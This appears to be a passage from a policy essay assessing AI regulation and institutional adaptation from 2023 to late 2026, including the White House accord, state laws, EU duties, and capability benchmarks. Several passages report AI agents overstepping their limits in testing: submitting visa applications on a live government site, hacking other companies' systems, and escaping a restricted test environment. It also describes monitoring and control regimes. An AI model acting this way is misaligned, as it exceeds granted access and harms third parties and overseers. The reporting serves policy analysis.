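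The administration partly changed course on June 2, 2026. A new order was meant to reduce burdensome regulation but also to strengthen information systems against attack, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Companies could give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The scheme was voluntary and gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

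On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and have independent board members oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

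The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced several. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring auditors before any auditing had begun.

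Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, so they had promised outside scrutiny twice in just over three years. The second promise covers more, because an auditor would examine a company's controls as well as its models.

The administration made a firmer demand in October. After Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website, the administration's AI task force told companies to report and remedy such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

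Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the practices define a new category, the control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. The agencies also asked companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the causes of failures and share near-misses. These measures could help officials learn which safeguards fail repeatedly. Hoefer adds that a candid report may help prevent the next incident, but plaintiffs and prosecutors could use it against the company that wrote it.

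The Justice Department added guidance on December 3 for prosecutors who review companies' compliance programs. Officials highlighted independent testing and controls on AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). This could give companies a reason to adopt such measures even if no law requires them.

### California and New York go further

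California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar aims and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

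Neither law requires a license or lets the state approve models in advance. Both go further than federal policy because companies cannot withdraw from them and the states can seek penalties. OpenAI supports both laws, although in 2024 it opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and argued that frontier safety was a federal matter. In August 2026, after its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI asked California to go beyond SB 53's reporting rules and require companies to monitor models during development.

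### From reaction to adaptation

Most of these measures show that officials reacted to AI. A smaller number count as adaptation.

| Measure | Binding on companies? | In force in December 2026? | Did a public release prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary commitments, July 2023 | No | Only as promises | Largely, through concern after ChatGPT |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes, for reports on the largest models | No, revoked in January 2025 | Largely, for the same reason |
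| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 | Partly; work began before ChatGPT |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Yes | No, postponed to December 2027 | No, proposed in 2021 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through years of debate over frontier models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No, starts in January 2027 | Indirectly, as in California |
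| US early-access scheme, June 2026 | No | Yes, for companies that choose to join | Probably not |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Signed, with its first deadlines still ahead | Partly a response to incidents in testing |
| US incident-reporting demand, October 2026 | Unclear; no stated penalties | Announced, with officials still designing the process in October | No, an incident in testing |

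The EU's duties for general-purpose models and SB 53 come closest to adaptation. Both bind companies, and both cover new models that cross a threshold without lawmakers having to pass another law. But they were slow to arrive. The EU duties took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release and SB 53 after 37 months, and the Commission could not fine a model provider until 44 months after the release. It is still uncertain whether either law has reduced harm, because a published safety plan protects people only if the plan is good and the company follows it.

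A quick government response to AI may not last. Executive Order 14110 would have made the United States look faster than Europe at the end of 2023, but two years later the order's reporting duty was gone and the EU's duties had begun.

The strongest evidence that gradual public release caused these responses comes from 2023. Senators had tried ChatGPT, and Hawley credited public awareness with making the hearing possible, though it did not lead to a law. The EU passed a law, but it had started work on it before most of its officials could have used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

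The American measures of 2026 fit OpenAI's argument less well. Fortune (2026) reported that when Trump signed the June order, Anthropic was limiting its powerful Mythos model to trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks. If concern about Mythos led to the order, officials were responding to a model that the public could not use. The October demand followed a model's actions in testing, and Mascellino connected the accord's language on unauthorized access to similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Three years of public AI may still have helped officials see why these events mattered, but their immediate reasons to act came from company disclosures and restricted access.

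### Was light or late regulation a choice?

Writing fewer rules, or starting them later, can be a considered decision, and the EU has a good case for its delay. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that negotiators wanted standards and other support to be ready before the duties began. Without standards, a company that sells hiring software may not know how accurate its product must be or how to prove it. The EU also kept its timetable for general-purpose models, which suggests that it had not simply given in to pressure for deregulation. Still, the lack of standards was itself a failure to prepare in time. Because of the delay, job applicants will not get the Act's main protections against faulty hiring software until five years after ChatGPT's release.

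In the United States, the Trump administration openly chose light regulation in 2025 to promote innovation and compete with China. In 2023, others had given different reasons for restraint. Federal agencies promised to use existing civil rights and consumer protection laws against harmful AI products. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the Senate that rules should cover risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and doubted that a new agency was needed. Senator John Kennedy suggested that Congress might regulate AI badly if it did not understand it.

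These arguments explain the administration's choices better than Congress's record. Senators from both parties wanted a law in 2023 and were still negotiating in 2026, so the lack of a law looks more like deadlock than a decision to wait. Senator Dick Durbin had warned at the 2023 hearing that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down". The administration revoked an order that required developers to share their safety tests, but by late 2026 it had returned to early access, outside audits and incident reports. That may be a sensible response to more dangerous models. Light regulation may have been a decision to wait until the risks were clearer, but the administration left most of these safeguards voluntary even after it saw enough risk to ask for them.

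## Did adaptation keep pace with what AI could do?

Schools and governments adapted more slowly than AI improved. The EU's first duties for general-purpose AI models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. By then the best public model's lead over the original ChatGPT was about four times GPT-4's lead in March 2023. A law can cover models that did not exist when legislators wrote it, so the duties were not obsolete, but people had spent those months using much stronger systems without the law's protection.

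### The lag in months and in capability

The research group Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model scores higher if it does well on tests that most other models fail. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a score of 118.6 for GPT-3.5, the series behind the first ChatGPT. The other scores below come from Epoch AI's record of the leading models.

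| Response | Took effect | Months after ChatGPT | Best public model at the time | Score | Points above GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana's guidance for schools | August 2024 | 21 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 11.4 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 28.9 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 37 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 36.5 |
| Power to fine companies that breach the EU duties | August 2026 | 44 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 43.9 |

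A rule that arrives a year late now also falls nearly twice as far behind AI capabilities as it did before April 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 a year afterward. By November 2026 the best score was 174. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the EU duties began. New York City took comments on its school guidance for about six weeks in spring 2026, and a new leading model, GPT-5.5 Pro, came out during that time.

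METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR expects it to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models when the EU duties began, at around 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, the time the EU left between the start of its duties and the first possible fines.

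These comparisons are rough. Epoch's range for GPT-3.5 is 104 to 122, and the group warns against relying on its estimates from before 2023. Even the top of that range would leave a gap of 25 points when the EU duties began. A bigger problem is that benchmarks favor work with answers a computer can check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the group's standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

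The same gain on the index can also add different amounts of harm in different areas. The first ChatGPT could already write a passable school essay, so the problem of essay cheating has grown much less than the scores have. But in computer security, a more capable model can find flaws that earlier ones missed. Louisiana's guidance may therefore have aged better than its 21-month lag suggests, while a safety test that was adequate in 2024 may no longer be adequate.

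Evaluators can also fall behind AI capabilities, which matters for the EU and California laws because they rely on companies to assess the risks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. A single evaluation took at least one to two weeks, and METR had no estimate yet for several recent models, including GPT-5.5.

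### Does slow diffusion leave enough time?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the same mismatch between capabilities, which change from month to month, and major laws, which take years. How much this matters depends on how quickly new capabilities change what people and organizations do.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly. A company can release a better model overnight, but other organizations have to build products with it, learn to trust them and reorganize their work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work. If AI spreads the same way, the gap on Epoch's index overstates the danger, and institutions have longer to respond than the release dates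 suggest.

This argument fits employers and hospitals better than schools. Students can use a chatbot at home without anyone's permission, and they took up AI before most schools had written rules for it. Criminals don't need an organization's approval either. Slow diffusion gives society less protection from changes that one person can make alone than from changes that depend on organizations.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani expected AI to keep improving quickly and called for institutional reform. They named societal resilience as the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with those who fear rapid change mainly about how much time there is to adapt. Both groups think governments have not used that time well enough.

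AI could also leave society less time to adapt by speeding up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modeled this loop, in which better models help researchers build still better ones, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They estimated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain per point since coding agents appeared at roughly 9%, and rising. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other work, which would give the economy more time to adjust but would not give regulators of frontier models more time.

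### Jobs and software security

OpenAI promised in 2023 that gradual release would give the economy time to adapt. Four years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagree about what changes the economy has to adapt to. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and young Canadians also lost ground in jobs with little exposure to AI.

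Because the findings are mixed, governments can reasonably hold back from expensive programs, but they also have reason to collect better data. OpenAI called for such data in November 2025, saying that AI's effect on jobs had been hard to anticipate. In April 2026 Altman wrote that governments may need to consider new economic models so that people share in AI's gains. Neither suggestion is a policy. The EU AI Act, the American state laws and the White House accord would do little for a graduate whom employers no longer want to train. The AI Act's postponed duties for hiring software come closest to helping, but they cover only how employers choose between applicants.

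The case for releasing AI in stages is stronger in software security. In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to trusted partners, which could look for flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable tool. A developer that does this can widen access once it sees that defenders have made progress. Anthropic has also had to repair its own systems. The Straits Times reported that in late 2026 the company moved staff to security and monitoring while it delayed its next model, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It is hard to judge that number without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

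The head start lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model. In July 2025, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, slightly higher than any model had scored before mid-April. The index measures general ability, not hacking in particular, but the score suggests that defenders have months rather than years. Small organizations may have less time because they install fixes late and are rarely among a developer's trusted partners.

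Restricted access also differs from the release of ChatGPT in that it helps defenders because the public does not have the model. Its success would be evidence for staged release of the kind OpenAI used for GPT-2, but little evidence about whether society adapts by using each new system.

### Did public release buy time or use it up?

Supporters of iterative deployment say that people learned things from released systems that they could not have learned from forecasts. OpenAI makes this argument about safety research, where it does not assume that theory can predict every problem. Institutions also responded to released systems. New York City officials changed their minds about ChatGPT after seeing teachers use it, and senators held their 2023 hearing because the public had suddenly noticed AI. A report about a hypothetical chatbot probably would not have had the same effect.

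However, what people learn from one system may not carry over to the next. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers had little to study. He is writing about alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), but his point applies equally to the public. A teacher who used ChatGPT in 2023 learned that it invented sources and wrote fluent essays, but this did little to prepare them for AI agents that break into computers.

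Critics object that ChatGPT's release was itself a sudden shock. OpenAI's best reply is that the technology had not jumped. Epoch dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, and developers could use it months before ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI had kept its models secret until GPT-5, and other companies had done the same, the public would have faced a system 31 points stronger than GPT-3.5 all at once. This reply is persuasive about capability, but the same months of gradual access for developers prompted almost no action from schools and legislatures. They finally acted because of the shock of a free chatbot that anyone could use.

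Other critics think ChatGPT's release set off a race that used up the time it was meant to provide. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the typical leader has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A defender of gradual release could welcome this, since frequent new models can mean smaller steps between them. They could also point out that progress sped up 17 months after ChatGPT's release, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which they might have done without ChatGPT. But smaller steps help only if people have time to respond to each one, and the best score was rising faster as well as more often.

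Nobody can say how much of this competition ChatGPT caused. Its popularity showed rivals and investors that there was a mass market, which probably sped up development. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading developer's position "also accelerates the field". The critics are probably right that public release lost some time, though nobody has shown that it lost more than it gained.

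The hardest objection to answer concerns models the public never sees. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during an internal test, and public experience with released products could not have prepared that company for it. AI companies also use their newest models to build the next ones, so a model can affect the pace of AI development before it is released, or even if it never is.

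The best reply is that outsiders can examine these models on the public's behalf. Amodei has proposed that evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks, and Anthropic has begun to allow it. This could alert regulators earlier than any product launch would. But it depends on inspection and disclosure instead of gradual release, and for now on the company's cooperation. Newsroom America noted that the public version of METR's November study of Anthropic was heavily redacted.

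### The statements of November 30, 2026

On November 30, 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic argued for limits on AI progress. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

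OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not propose a level for that limit, say who would check compliance, or set a penalty. Stephen Downes, an education researcher, read OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle of safeguards before progress, which would be a constraint if someone enforced it. But the proposed limit does not yet restrict anyone, because it can move and has no starting level or anyone to check compliance.

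Amodei outlined a law that would include "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself without human control. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

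Such a delay is substantial for a company in that race, but not for an institution. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch's index rises by about half a point in 14 days and 1.6 points in six weeks. Even if every developer stopped for six weeks, a legislature would gain only that much time toward a process that took the EU 32 months. The mathematician Olle Häggström dismissed the 14-day wait as inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful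 AI first.

Both statements are compatible with the idea that society needs time. Amodei, who was not defending OpenAI's strategy, had argued in September that a slower pace would allow more public deliberation. OpenAI still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In 2023 it had said it would change its deployment plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. The pause and the proposed limits look like an application of that 2023 condition, and they go further by covering the development of models as well as their release.

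OpenAI's first threshold would depend on whether people can monitor the models, and Anthropic's waiting period is a fixed number of days. A developer could satisfy both, though, while schools, employers and legislatures were still working out how to respond to the previous model. OpenAI wants people to keep control of the future, and says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. *Governance of superintelligence*, which OpenAI published in May 2023, said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI, and that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. OpenAI's 2026 proposal did not specify one either.
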